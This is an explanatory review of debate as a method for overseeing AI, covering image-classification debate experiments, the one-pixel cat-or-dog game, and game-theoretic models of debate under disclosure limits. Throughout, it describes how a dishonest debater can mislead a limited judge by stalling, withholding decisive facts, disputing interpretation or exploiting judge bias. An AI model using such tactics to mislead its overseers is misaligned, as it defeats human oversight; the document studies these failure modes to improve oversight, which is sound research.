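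The two-turn debates beat the four-turn debates in almost every case, often by five points or more. This result fits poorly with the idea that debaters should disclose evidence in the smallest possible steps, and the experimenters have no clear explanation for it. Limited search may be part of the reason. Against the frozen judge, where the agents could examine every play, alternating single cells did about as well as revealing two at a time on selection accuracy, and slightly better on judge accuracy. With trained judges, the 1,296 plays examined covered 0.37% of the possibilities in the two-turn game and 0.09% in the four-turn game. But the two experiments differed in their judges as well as their searches, so the cause remains uncertain.

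### Does it matter who revealed a cell?

The trained judges received the two sides' cells through separate inputs, so, unlike the 2018 judge, they could learn to account for why a debater had chosen a cell.

To test whether they did, the experimenters trained a matching control judge for each debate. The agents still chose the cells strategically, but the program shuffled the cells before the judge saw them, so the judge couldn't tell which agent had revealed each cell or when.

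When the classes were hidden and the opponent named no class, shuffling lowered judge accuracy on MNIST from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debates and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn debates. The drop could mean that the judges had learned to use the conflict between the debaters. It could also reflect the loss of a strong hint, since the judges had to work out what the first debater was claiming, and knowing which cells came from that debater helps them do so.

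When the judges could see the claim, the advantage mostly disappeared. The judge scored 93.3% and its control 94.1% in the two-turn debates, and 88.9% and 87.9% in the four-turn debates. This suggests that the judges that couldn't see the classes had mainly been using the cells to guess the claim. However, the judges that saw the classes also had a somewhat different network design, which may explain part of the change.

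### When both debaters name the same answer

The two rows near 58% in the table show a failure of the rules themselves. In those debates, the opponent names a class early and may name the same one as the first debater. The first debater's payoff is J(a) − J(b), where J(a) is the judge's confidence in the first debater's class a and J(b) is the judge's confidence in the opponent's class b. The opponent's payoff is the negative of this.

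If the first debater names the right digit and every rival digit would lose, the opponent's best option is to name the same digit. The payoff is then J(a) − J(a) = 0 whichever cells they reveal, so neither debater gains by choosing cells carefully, and the judge sees what are effectively random cells. The judge's accuracy drops to about 58%, slightly below the 60.6% of the original judge on random cells, while the first debater still names the true digit on 89% to 94% of pictures.

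When the judge can see the claims, it can accept the digit that both debaters named, which is why the same rule scores 94.0% in the last column. That score hides the problem, and people reading the debate would still learn little from it about why the answer is correct.

Forbidding agreement would fix this in the digit game. But it would again reward an agent for fooling the judge, which Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid by letting both debaters give the same answer. The 2026 experimenters also object that, although two digits are plainly the same or different, there is no reliable test for whether two free-form answers really disagree. Other researchers allow agreement in a different way. In the code and logic experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a critic reads a proposed answer and may agree or disagree with it.

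The repair proposed in the forum post is to let the opponent name its class last, after the debaters have revealed all four cells. The opponent will choose whichever class the judge then favours most, so the first debater's payoff becomes

J(a) − max over b of J(b).

This is zero if the judge already favours a on the cells shown, and negative otherwise. The first debater again needs cells that support its claim, and the opponent needs cells that make some other class look better. With the classes hidden, judge accuracy recovers to 87.8% in two turns and 81.4% in four.

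Under the repaired rule, only the first debater has to commit in advance, so the opponent can wait to see which wrong digit looks most plausible, much as the dishonest debater could in the 2018 game without precommitment. With hidden classes, accuracy is also lower than when the opponent names no class. The experimenters still prefer the repaired rule because an opponent that never has to defend an alternative can criticize too easily, and may leave the judge less confident in good answers than it should be.

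### How far the results carry

Debate's weak results may be specific to these image datasets. In them, the class that looks best on random evidence is usually the true one, so averaging over random cells is hard to beat. Few real questions are like this. The experimenters point out that random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a specific question about it, and that a human judge's average impression of them might be biased towards a wrong answer. Someone has to find the relevant passage, and an opponent may be more useful when that person could be withholding a better one.

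The judges are also very small networks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate between language models improved on consultancy only when the judge exceeded a certain level of capability. If a similar threshold exists for pictures, a network with a few layers might fall below it.

In some settings, debate has kept its advantage even with a trained judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that an untrained judge in an earlier comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time. The speaker's team then trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate still came out ahead. Similarly, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges of a reading task became more accurate as debaters learned to win, but not as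 consultants learned to persuade.

Unlike those debates, the image game contains no arguments. This could matter because a judge with unlimited computing power could work out every argument from the evidence alone, while a limited judge might need the debaters to work out some of them. The experimenters therefore suspect that debate helps most when the judge is short of computing power rather than evidence. A disclosure limit on pictures leaves the judge short of evidence, so it may be a poor test of what an opponent can add.

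In one variant, the agents could make a minimal form of argument by attaching one bit, a 0 or a 1, to each revealed cell. The bits had no fixed meaning, but the judge could learn to interpret them during training. On whitened FashionMNIST, the judge's accuracy in two-turn debate was 71.7% without the bits and 71.9% with them, while in consultancy it fell from 73.5% to 72.5%. The bits gave no clear benefit on CIFAR-10 either. The judges did respond to them, but the first debater used them mainly to repeat the class it had already named. Four bits leave little room for an argument, and unlike ordinary language, they had no meaning that the judge could understand from the start.

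## The cat-or-dog game: one pixel each and unlimited talk

The debaters in the digit experiments couldn't speak. Irving and colleagues also designed a game for people in which the debaters can talk freely, but each can show the judge only one pixel.

### How a game goes

Two debaters can see a photograph of either a cat or a dog, and the judge can't. One debater has to argue for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. Irving and colleagues recommend assigning the sides at random, because people who choose for themselves might both tell the truth out of habit.

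The debaters may say anything and may draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees only the rectangles, on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel over the whole debate. Everything else, including what a debater says a rectangle contains, is a claim made without revealing any of the photograph. A similar game could use a hidden Wikipedia page, with one revealed word instead of one pixel.

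In the paper's example, the photograph shows a cat. Alice is honest, and Bob has to argue for a dog.

1. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye.
2. Bob can't admit that this is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green thing is a blade of it.
3. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue, so there would be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.
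4. Bob needs another lie to protect the first. The two continue until they disagree about the colour of one particular pixel and Bob can't think of a plausible way out.
5. Alice reveals that pixel and wins.

In step 2, Bob disputes what the green thing in the centre is, not whether it is green. Alice makes progress by working out what his story implies about other parts of the picture.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a paper calling for experiments on human judges, gives another example, in which the debate ends before anyone reveals a pixel. The photograph shows a puppy, and the honest debater points out a long, floppy ear. The liar outlines part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater says that the cat's head would then be where there is only brick. The liar answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater replies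 that an edge would then cross a certain rectangle, but the rectangle is all one colour, and the liar resigns.

### Why one pixel might be enough

The judge would learn almost nothing from two pixels alone. Irving and colleagues argue that the one-pixel limit still isn't serious, because a debater can describe a pixel's colour in words and the opponent can punish a lie about it.

Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. Bob can see the photograph, so if she is lying, he can reveal the pixel and win. The judge can therefore take his silence as an admission that the pixel is green. Alice can predict this, so she has no reason to lie. The same reasoning applies to every pixel she describes, and she could describe hundreds without either debater revealing one. Irving and colleagues conclude that the only real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to understand it.

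The argument depends on several conditions:

- Bob knows the truth and hasn't used up his pixel.
- Alice's claim is exact enough for one pixel to contradict it.
- The judge treats one exposed lie as decisive, even a small one.

If the judge dismisses the lie as a slip, Bob has used his only check and Alice can lie more freely afterwards. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a version in which the debaters reveal their pixels only at the end, so both threats last for the whole conversation. Bob still has to choose which of Alice's claims to expose.

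Even when all the conditions hold, a liar can agree about every pixel and lie about what the pixels add up to.

### The evidence from informal play

Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew what they were doing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also says that the honest debater won most of the time. Neither paper reports how many games were played or gives a figure for the judge's accuracy, and the 2018 paper leaves formal tests to future work.

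The honest side probably succeeded in part because it is hard to lie quickly. A judge could ask each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest debater would only have to look, while the liar would have to invent details that fit together. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives this trick as a reason not to run a full experiment without more careful design, since it ruins the game in the honest player's favour. In their own games, Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, so the talk was not quite unlimited.

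An AI debater might be able to invent a consistent false picture without slowing down. A human liar could get some of the same help by using software to find a similar photograph of the other animal and describing that. No one seems to have tested this since, or to have run a formal trial of the one-pixel rule. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews later experiments on hidden information, which used written texts instead of photographs.

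### What one pixel can settle

The most detailed account of playing comes from Vaniver, who tried several games on OpenAI's public website. According to Shah's summary in *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (2018), he became more optimistic about debate but worried that its success depended on using toy examples.

Eye shape suited the game well. If the debater arguing for a cat draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, some pixels lie inside the square but outside the narrow box. The debaters must disagree about whether those pixels belong to the dark pupil, so revealing one can settle the dispute. This doesn't help if the cat's pupils are wide and round.

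Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but Vaniver found it basically impossible to prove they were there with one pixel. A whisker is a thin line that stands out from its surroundings, and a single light pixel could equally be white fur or a reflection on dark fur. It would take a great many rectangles to show the line.

Vague colour words cause a different problem. If a liar calls a light grey pixel "medium grey", the judge can't tell from that pixel alone which description is right. The honest debater may also hesitate to use the reveal on a small lie, because a bigger lie could follow. A liar could therefore get away with many small distortions.

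One reader of Vaniver's account replied that debaters should give exact colour values. AI systems have no need to talk about subjective impressions, and they would learn to stop if the judge ruled against them for it. Exact values deal with the grey pixel, because a single reveal can expose any false number. They also help with whiskers, because an honest debater can list the values of many pixels along the whisker and beside it, and the opponent has to accept the list or challenge an entry.

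Exact values work even against a liar who describes a subtly altered copy of the photograph. The copy might, for instance, be one that an image-recognition program classifies as the other animal, although no pixel differs from the original by more than a few brightness levels. Even the largest difference would be too small to describe in ordinary colour words, but the liar's number for that pixel would still be wrong. This error would decide the debate only if the judge was strict enough to count it.

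Long lists of numbers can overload the judge, which disclosure limits are supposed to prevent. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels takes 1,200 numbers, three for each pixel. In the extreme case, each debater dictates the entire photograph and then names one pixel where the other's version is false. The honest debater should win, but the judge must take in two whole photographs. Vaniver objected that this makes sense only when talk takes few resources and checking takes many. In the intended uses of debate, the judge's time for evaluating arguments is also a scarce resource. Colour names and labels such as "ear" compress the picture, so debaters have a legitimate reason to use them.

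A liar could also give five reasons to believe the animal is a dog, and the honest debater would have to use their only pixel to disprove just one. Under the original rules, refuting one point should be enough. Irving and colleagues add that the judge can punish a debater for misleading statements even if exposing them leaves the original question unanswered. They suggest that when a case rests on several weak pieces of evidence, debaters state their confidence in each one, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They want experiments before anyone relies on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

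These rules help if at least one of the five reasons contains a false claim that can be checked. If all five are true but the liar exaggerates their importance, the honest debater has to argue about that importance, and revealing a pixel won't help.

### Agreeing on the pixels and disputing what they mean

In one of Vaniver's games, a player revealed a pixel from what they called the animal's pupil. Its colour was about #404040, a dark grey with red, green and blue each at 64 out of 255. The opponent then revealed a neighbouring pixel from the real pupil, which was almost black at about #080808, with each value at 8. The first player had given the pixel's true colour but wrongly said it came from the pupil, and exact colour values wouldn't have prevented that.

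Revealing a pixel best settles a question when the debaters disagree about its colour but agree about what each colour would mean. If both accept that a dark pixel in a certain place would show the animal's nose, revealing that pixel settles whether the nose is there. But if the animal is a black cat, one debater can say that the dark pixel is the nose and the other that it is chest fur. Revealing the pixel doesn't settle that dispute, because both already agree that it is dark.

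The green-eye example shows one way to turn a dispute over meaning back into a dispute over fact. Bob's blade of grass explains the green pixel, but it also implies something about the pixels above and below. The honest debater can keep drawing out such implications until one is false. This works only if the false interpretation leads to a wrong prediction somewhere in the photograph and the judge accepts that the prediction follows. Alice's argument fails, for example, if the judge doesn't know that grass grows in long blades.

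Vaniver's games suggest that this background knowledge matters a lot. In one, he argued honestly that the animal was a cat because its coat was tortoiseshell, a pattern he said dogs can't have. A judge who didn't know this would have had to trust him, and he could have stated an invented fact about coats just as confidently. In another game he was the judge, and both debaters agreed on a coat colour that he believed only dogs have. Neither debater mentioned this, and the one arguing for a cat apparently hadn't realized it, so the decisive point came from Vaniver's own knowledge.

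Debaters can sometimes fill such gaps by educating the judge, for example by pointing to the relevant passage in a textbook. This works for coat patterns if the judge can consult a trustworthy source, which in effect adds a second kind of verified disclosure. The reader who suggested it conceded that it won't always be possible and didn't know what to do when it isn't.

A judge can also check some inferences without understanding their subject. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that an object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the object is therefore unique. A judge with basic mathematical knowledge can see that it is, without knowing what an adjoint or a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make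 readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

Most disputes over evidence don't have this form. Two AI advisers could agree on every laboratory result for a drug that clears ageing cells from the body. One might say that the drug lengthens life by removing those cells, and the other that it shortens life because many cells die at once. The judge would then have to weigh the two effects. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine through a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure it works in general. If the weighing depends on a method the judge doesn't know, a debater would first have to convince the judge that it is sound, which might be impossible.

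### When neither debater is sure

The one-pixel threat also depends on the debaters knowing which animal is in the photograph. In a game that other players described to Vaniver, the picture was an ambiguous drawing. One debater thought it showed a cat and the other thought it showed a dog. Both believed they had the liar's role, so each argued against their own view. The animal had huge round pupils, a pink triangular nose, pointed ears and fur drawn more like a dog's. The debaters could agree on every pixel of the ears and still dispute whether the ears looked more like a cat's or a dog's.

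Listing exact values doesn't help here, because neither side is misreporting anything. Irving and colleagues say the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. The opponent can win by showing that the question does have an answer. The cat-or-dog game doesn't allow such an admission, since each player has to defend one of the two animals. In a version that allowed it, the judge would need to set the standard carefully, because debate stops being useful if "nobody can tell" wins too easily. Irving and colleagues note that developers could detect only some of the ways of getting this balance wrong.

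The closest later experiment, Adhikari and Lapata's *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), tested sincere disagreement instead of lying. AI models with access to an image debated questions about it before a judge model that could read only text. The debaters were drawn from four small models, and two of them debated a question only if they had answered it differently, so each defended its own answer. They could not reveal any pixels. The judge read each debater's description of the image and two rounds of argument, and on multiple-choice questions it could reject both answers. In the consultancy version, the judge questioned one model about that model's answer. The table gives accuracy on the disputed questions, averaged over three collections of questions about images.

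| Model | Its own answers | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate beat consultancy for every model, but its lead shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest to 0.6 for the strongest. The lead may have been larger for weak models partly because their opponents usually had more knowledge. The judge was also a much larger model trained to reason, so it may have worked out some answers from the descriptions on its own. The results suggest that a judge can get useful information from unverified talk when the debaters are sincere, but they don't show how well the judge would do against a debater trained to win.

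*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested language models on subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a ground truth. The experimenters gave the judge a persona, such as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. Models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own prior view. They were more persuasive when they argued for their prior view, but in direct comparisons, arguments against it received higher ratings for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance.

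## Two mathematical models of debate with a fixed number of facts

The image experiments measured how particular programs did on particular pictures. With a mathematical model, researchers can assume that the debaters never make mistakes and work out exactly when the judge will reach the right answer under a given disclosure limit. The first model, by two economists, has five facts, and the judge hears only two. The second, designed with AI debate in mind, allows any number of facts and shows how many the debaters need. In both, a judge who saw all the facts would always reach the right answer, so the limit can only reduce accuracy. The limit represents the judge's lack of time or patience to hear everything.

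### Five facts, of which the judge hears two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a judge who must choose between two outcomes. Five facts bear on the choice, and each supports either debater 1 or debater 2. The debater supported by at least three facts should win. If each fact is equally likely to support either debater, there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely cases, and debater 1 should win 16 of them.

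Both debaters know all five facts and the judge knows none. Debaters can only show the judge facts that support their own side, and they can't fake them. Three supporting facts from one debater would settle the debate, so Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two disclosures in total. They look for the judging rule that produces the fewest wrong verdicts when the debaters know the rule and play perfectly against it.

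Suppose only debater 1 speaks and shows two of the five facts. If any two supporting facts win, the verdict is wrong in all ten cases where exactly two facts support debater 1. A better rule divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requires two supporting facts from the same group. Any three supporting facts include at least two from the same group, so debater 1 still wins every case they should win. The rule gives the wrong verdict only in the four cases where exactly two facts support debater 1 and both are in the same group.

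If the debaters each show one fact at the same time, every rule leads to at least five mistakes. One rule that leads to exactly five arranges the facts in a circle, and debater 2 wins by showing a neighbour of debater 1's fact. In ten cases neither debater has a sure way to win, so each wins half the time, which counts as five mistakes.

The best results come when debater 1 shows one fact and debater 2 replies with one. This rule makes three mistakes:

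| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose facts 1, 2 and 5 support debater 1, who therefore deserves to win. If debater 1 opens with fact 2, debater 2 replies with fact 3 and wins. Opening with fact 5 also fails, because debater 2 can reply with fact 4. But if debater 1 opens with fact 1, the only winning reply is fact 2, which debater 2 doesn't have. A perfect debater finds this opening, so the judge reaches the right verdict.

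Debater 1 wins wrongly when only facts 1 and 2 support them, or only facts 3 and 4. In the third mistake, debater 2 wins even though facts 1, 3 and 5 support debater 1, because debater 2 can answer each of those facts with fact 2 or fact 4.

No sequential rule can do better. Debater 1 wins by opening with a fact only if that fact and every reply that would beat it support debater 1. These facts form the opening's winning set. There are five possible openings, so there are at most five winning sets.

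- A set of one fact causes five mistakes, because debater 1 wins with that fact alone or with that fact and any one other.
- A set of two facts causes one mistake, in the case where debater 1 has exactly those two.
- Debater 1 should win all ten cases in which exactly three facts support them. A two-fact set covers three of these cases, and a three-fact set covers one.

With two two-fact sets, the five openings cover at most 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 of the ten cases. The two sets cause at least two mistakes and the uncovered cases add at least one, so there are at least three. With one two-fact set, the openings cover at most seven cases, so there are at least four mistakes. With none, they cover at most five, so there are at least five mistakes. Three or more two-fact sets cause at least three mistakes by themselves.

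The judge is wrong in 9.4% of cases with the best sequential debate, 12.5% with the best single speaker and 15.6% with the best simultaneous debate. Adding an opponent therefore helps only if the opponent can reply, and then by only one case in 32.

### Why a reply's force depends on what it answers

All five facts carry the same weight, but under the best rule debater 2 can defeat fact 1 by replying with fact 2 but not with fact 3. This is because the judge also learns from a reply which replies debater 2 couldn't make.

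Suppose debater 1 shows fact 1 and debater 2 replies with fact 3. Taken literally, this gives each side one fact. Debater 1 needs two of the other three, so each side has a 50% chance of being right. But if fact 2 supported debater 2, debater 2 would have won by showing it, so it must support debater 1. Debater 1 then needs only one of facts 4 and 5, and has at least one of them in three cases out of four. A judge who considers what debater 2 left out therefore puts debater 1's chance of being right at 75%.

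If debater 2 replies with fact 2 instead, the judge can infer that debater 1 had no winning opening, because debater 1 opened with a fact that debater 2 could answer. That rules out the cases where facts 3 and 4 both support debater 1, and those where facts 4 and 5 both do. Debater 1 deserves to win in only one of the five remaining cases, a 20% chance, even though the literal score is again one all.

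The order matters as well. If debater 1 opens with fact 1 and debater 2 replies with fact 3, debater 1 wins. Debater 1 also wins if he opens with fact 3 and debater 2 replies with fact 1, even though the judge has seen the two facts support opposite sides in both debates. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one such pair. Five facts make ten pairs, but an optimal rule lists at most eight winning replies, so in at least two pairs neither fact is a winning reply to the other.

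People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and they had time to mention only one city where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of a separate group of 62 students chose Brussels.

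Students might have assumed that neighbouring countries have similar schools, so another question used television schedules. The opponent quotes an expert who preferred channel A on Tuesday, and the student can reply that the same expert preferred channel B on either Wednesday or Thursday. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday was the better reply. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that skipping Wednesday sounds like an admission that the expert did not favour channel B that day. The surveys are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein say the idea needs more experiments.

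The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people infer more from a remark than its literal meaning by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Glazer and Rubinstein point out in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that a judge can't assume this about debaters. The inferences above require only that each debater wants to win.

Correct inferences don't guarantee a good result, though. The judge has no reason to abandon the three-mistake rule after hearing both sides, but other patterns of play are also stable. In one, debater 1 always shows the lowest-numbered fact that supports them, and debater 2 replies with the next fact that supports debater 2. Suppose only facts 1 and 2 support debater 1. Debater 1 shows fact 1 and debater 2 shows fact 3. The judge correctly infers that fact 2 supports debater 1, counts two facts against one, and wrongly rules for debater 1. This pattern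 leads to seven mistakes rather than three, even though the debaters and the judge all behave rationally.

The best rule is also hard to use, because it unintuitively requires debaters to answer Bangkok with Manila but Manila with either Cairo or Brussels. If the judge can only distinguish the two Far Eastern cities from the other three, the best sequential rule is to demand a reply from the same region, and the judge makes seven mistakes. If the facts lie in a line and the judge can only ask for a neighbouring fact in reply, the judge makes five mistakes under the best rule. The judge makes only four by hearing a single speaker who must show two cities from the same region, so hearing one side is better than holding a debate with rules this simple.

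### Allowing an unproven claim

The judge makes no mistakes if debater 1 may make a claim without proving it. Debater 1 names three facts and claims that they all support debater 1's side, and debater 2 wins only by showing that one of them doesn't. If at least three facts support debater 1, they can name three of those, and debater 2 can't refute any of them. If fewer do, any list of three must include a fact that supports debater 2, who can point to it and win.

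This rule limits disclosure more than the others do. The judge sees at most one verified fact and is right in all 32 cases. The list of three is a claim made without proof, but the threat of a reveal deters lying, as in the cat-or-dog game. Glazer and Rubinstein mention the rule only in passing because they wanted to study how debaters answer evidence with evidence.

Concessions can also remove the mistakes, even when every statement has to be true. Under another rule, debater 1 may either show a supporting fact or admit that some fact supports debater 2, and each move has its own list of replies that win for debater 2. When facts 1, 3 and 5 support debater 1, debater 1 loses under the best ordinary rule but wins under this one by conceding fact 4. Debater 2 must then answer with fact 1, 3 or 5, none of which supports debater 2. The concession adds almost no support to debater 1's case, but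 it lets debater 1 choose which facts debater 2 must produce.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey drop the restriction to five facts but give the debaters a less perceptive judge. In their model, which they call feature debate, a world is an endless list of features w = (w₁, w₂, w₃, …), each a number from 0 to 1. A feature might be the brightness of a pixel, or the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes. The question under debate has a true answer f(w), which is also between 0 and 1. The debate goes like this:

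1. Both debaters see the whole world and simultaneously name their answers, a₁ and a₂.
2. A random draw decides who goes first. The debaters then take turns revealing one new feature each, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge, who knows how likely each world was at the start, works out the average value of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features. This average is the posterior mean, written f̂.
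4. Debater 1 receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that.

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If debater 1 answers 0.9, debater 2 answers 0.3, and the judge's final belief is 0.7, the answers are 0.2 and 0.4 away from that belief, so debater 1 receives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

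N disclosures per debater are enough if the true answer depends on at most N features. Suppose Alice names the true answer and then reveals all the features that matter. The judge then knows f(w), so f̂ = f(w) regardless of what Bob reveals. If Bob's answer is b, Alice receives |f(w) − b|, which is positive unless Bob also told the truth. Any false answer therefore loses to this strategy, and two perfect debaters will both name the true answer. Alice can reveal every relevant feature without Bob's help, so the theorem's limit is based on one debater's N disclosures rather than the 2N that the judge sees.

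Kovařík and Carey show that if a debate discloses only N features and the answer depends on N + 1, the error in the worst world can be 1, the maximum. For another kind of question, the error is 1/2 on average over all worlds.

### When one side needs more facts than the other

The worst-case failure comes from questions about whether several things are all true. Suppose a launch is safe only if five valves all work, and the judge thinks each has an even chance of working. All five do work, and each debater may disclose three facts. Alice shows that three of the valves work. Bob discloses the colours of three pipes, which are irrelevant to safety. The judge still doesn't know whether the other two valves work, so the judge gives the launch a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of being safe.

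Knowing this, perfect debaters both answer 1/4, which is wrong by 3/4. Alice can't gain by insisting on the truth, because the judge will end up closer to 1/4 whatever she says. The judge would reach 1/2 with four disclosures and certainty with five. If Bob had been right, disclosing one broken valve would have been enough.

When one valve remains unknown, the judge's belief equals the chance that this valve works. The error therefore approaches 1 as working valves become rarer. Kovařík and Carey get an error of exactly 1 by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and counting it as true only if it equals 1, to which the judge assigns probability 0.

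This failure depends heavily on the judge's naivety. The judge in feature debate treats the revealed features as if nobody had chosen them. Bob would have shown a broken valve if there had been one, but he spent the debate on the colours of pipes. The judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's model would infer from this that no valve was broken and conclude that the launch is safe, even if each debater could make only one disclosure.

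### When the verdict depends on the last fact

Now suppose that five switches control a light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Even if the judge knows four of the switches, the fifth determines whether the light is on, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until all five are known. With three disclosures each, the debaters could together reveal all five. But the debater with the false answer prefers that the judge stay at 1/2 rather than learn the truth, so it reveals irrelevant features instead. The only optimal answer is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 in every world.

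Kovařík and Carey measure how far the judge's final answer is from the truth, not whether the judge would have done better without the debate. The switches example is a milder failure than it would seem from the error alone, because the judge began and ended at 1/2. The debate wasted time but didn't mislead the judge. Even in the valve example, the judge moved towards the truth, from 1/32 to 1/4.

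The judge's belief can also swing wildly. Suppose the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but all five are up. As the debaters reveal them one at a time, the judge's belief that the light is on changes like this:

| Switches revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the light is on | 5% | 96% | 3% | 98% | 1% | 100% |

After every disclosure the judge is nearly certain, because they expect the remaining switches to be down. With two disclosures each, the debater who speaks last wins, because they can disclose one more switch to flip the judge's belief or an irrelevant feature to leave it unchanged.

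If the judge's expectations are accurate, all five switches will be up only once in ten billion times, so this case is hardly a reason to distrust debate. But a judge who wrongly believes that the switches are usually down could often find all five up. Kovařík and Carey therefore warn that their worst cases might become common if the judge is biased.

### When an objection uses up a reply

A dishonest debater can also make the honest one waste disclosures. Suppose the judge is about 90% confident that a drug is safe. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the drug has a side effect that would make it unsafe, unless it also has an equally rare property that neutralizes the effect. At first, this possibility lowers the judge's confidence by only about 0.1 percentage points.

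Then Bob reveals that the drug has the side effect, and the judge's belief drops to 0.09%. Alice reveals the neutralizing property, and the belief returns to 90%. Both disclosures are true, but Alice has used up one that she needed for something else. If she has five disclosures and her case takes three, answering three such objections leaves her only two for her case.

Some objections take more facts to answer than others. If neutralizing the side effect depends on six separate properties, Alice can't answer Bob's objection with five disclosures, so he wins by disclosing one fact.

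Stalling doesn't contradict the theorem that N disclosures suffice, because the objections and their answers also affect whether the drug is safe and so count among the features the true answer depends on. In the example with three objections, the answer depends on 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 features, but Alice has only five disclosures. A question that seems to depend on three facts may depend on many more once an opponent searches for complications.

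### Adding up points for and against

Feature debate works better when each fact counts separately, like the pros and cons of a car. Kovařík and Carey model this with facts that are statistically independent given the true answer. The judge's belief is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the judge assigns to the answer. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

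The strategy for both debaters is then simply to show the strongest points on their own side. The order of speaking makes no difference, and neither debater can create a surprise by combining facts. But the limit can favour the wrong side if that side's evidence is concentrated in a few strong points.

Suppose the judge starts at 50%. Ten facts favor the better-supported answer, each by 0.5 points, and one misleading fact favors the other answer by 2 points. After revealing the misleading fact, the debater for the other answer has only irrelevant facts left.

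| Disclosures each | Sum | Judge's log-odds | Probability of the better-supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 − 2 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.5 − 2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 4 | 2 − 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 − 2 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 5 − 2 | +3 | 95% |

With one disclosure each, the debate moves an undecided judge to 82% confidence in the wrong answer. This is worse than the valve or switch cases, because the judge would have been better off without the debate. With five disclosures each, the judge leans toward the right answer, but they reach the correct confidence, 95%, only when all eleven relevant facts have been disclosed.

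In general, the judge's log-odds are off by the difference between the evidence that each side has not disclosed. After one disclosure each, one side has nine facts left, worth 4.5 in total, and the other has none. Adding 4.5 to the judge's log-odds of −1.5 gives the correct +3.

If the debaters lead with their strongest points, the judge can sometimes tell early who will win. Suppose the debaters have answered 1 and 0, and each has three disclosures. After the first round the log-odds are −1.5. The losing side's best fact was worth 0.5, so its remaining two can add at most 1, which is too little to bring the log-odds back to zero. The judge can therefore stop after the first round without changing the result, though that result is wrong, because the misleading side wins when each side has three disclosures.

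The judge could also bound the error. If the misleading side reveals an irrelevant fact, it must have run out of relevant facts in its favour, so every relevant fact still hidden favours the other side. With three disclosures each, a judge who knew that seven relevant facts remained, each worth at most 0.5, could place the full answer between −0.5 and +3. But this again requires the judge to ask why a debater chose a particular fact.

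### Testing a debate by swapping the order

When nobody knows the truth, a developer can't compare a debate's result with it. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking instead how much it matters who speaks last.

Suppose two perfect debaters hold the same debate twice. In the first debate, the one who wants a high f̂ goes first and the one who wants a low f̂ goes last. In the second, they swap. Going last never hurts a debater in this model, so the judge's final belief can't be higher in the first debate than in the second. Say it is 0.3 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the order is random, every answer between 0.3 and 0.8 is equally good for a perfect debater, and no answer outside that range is as good.

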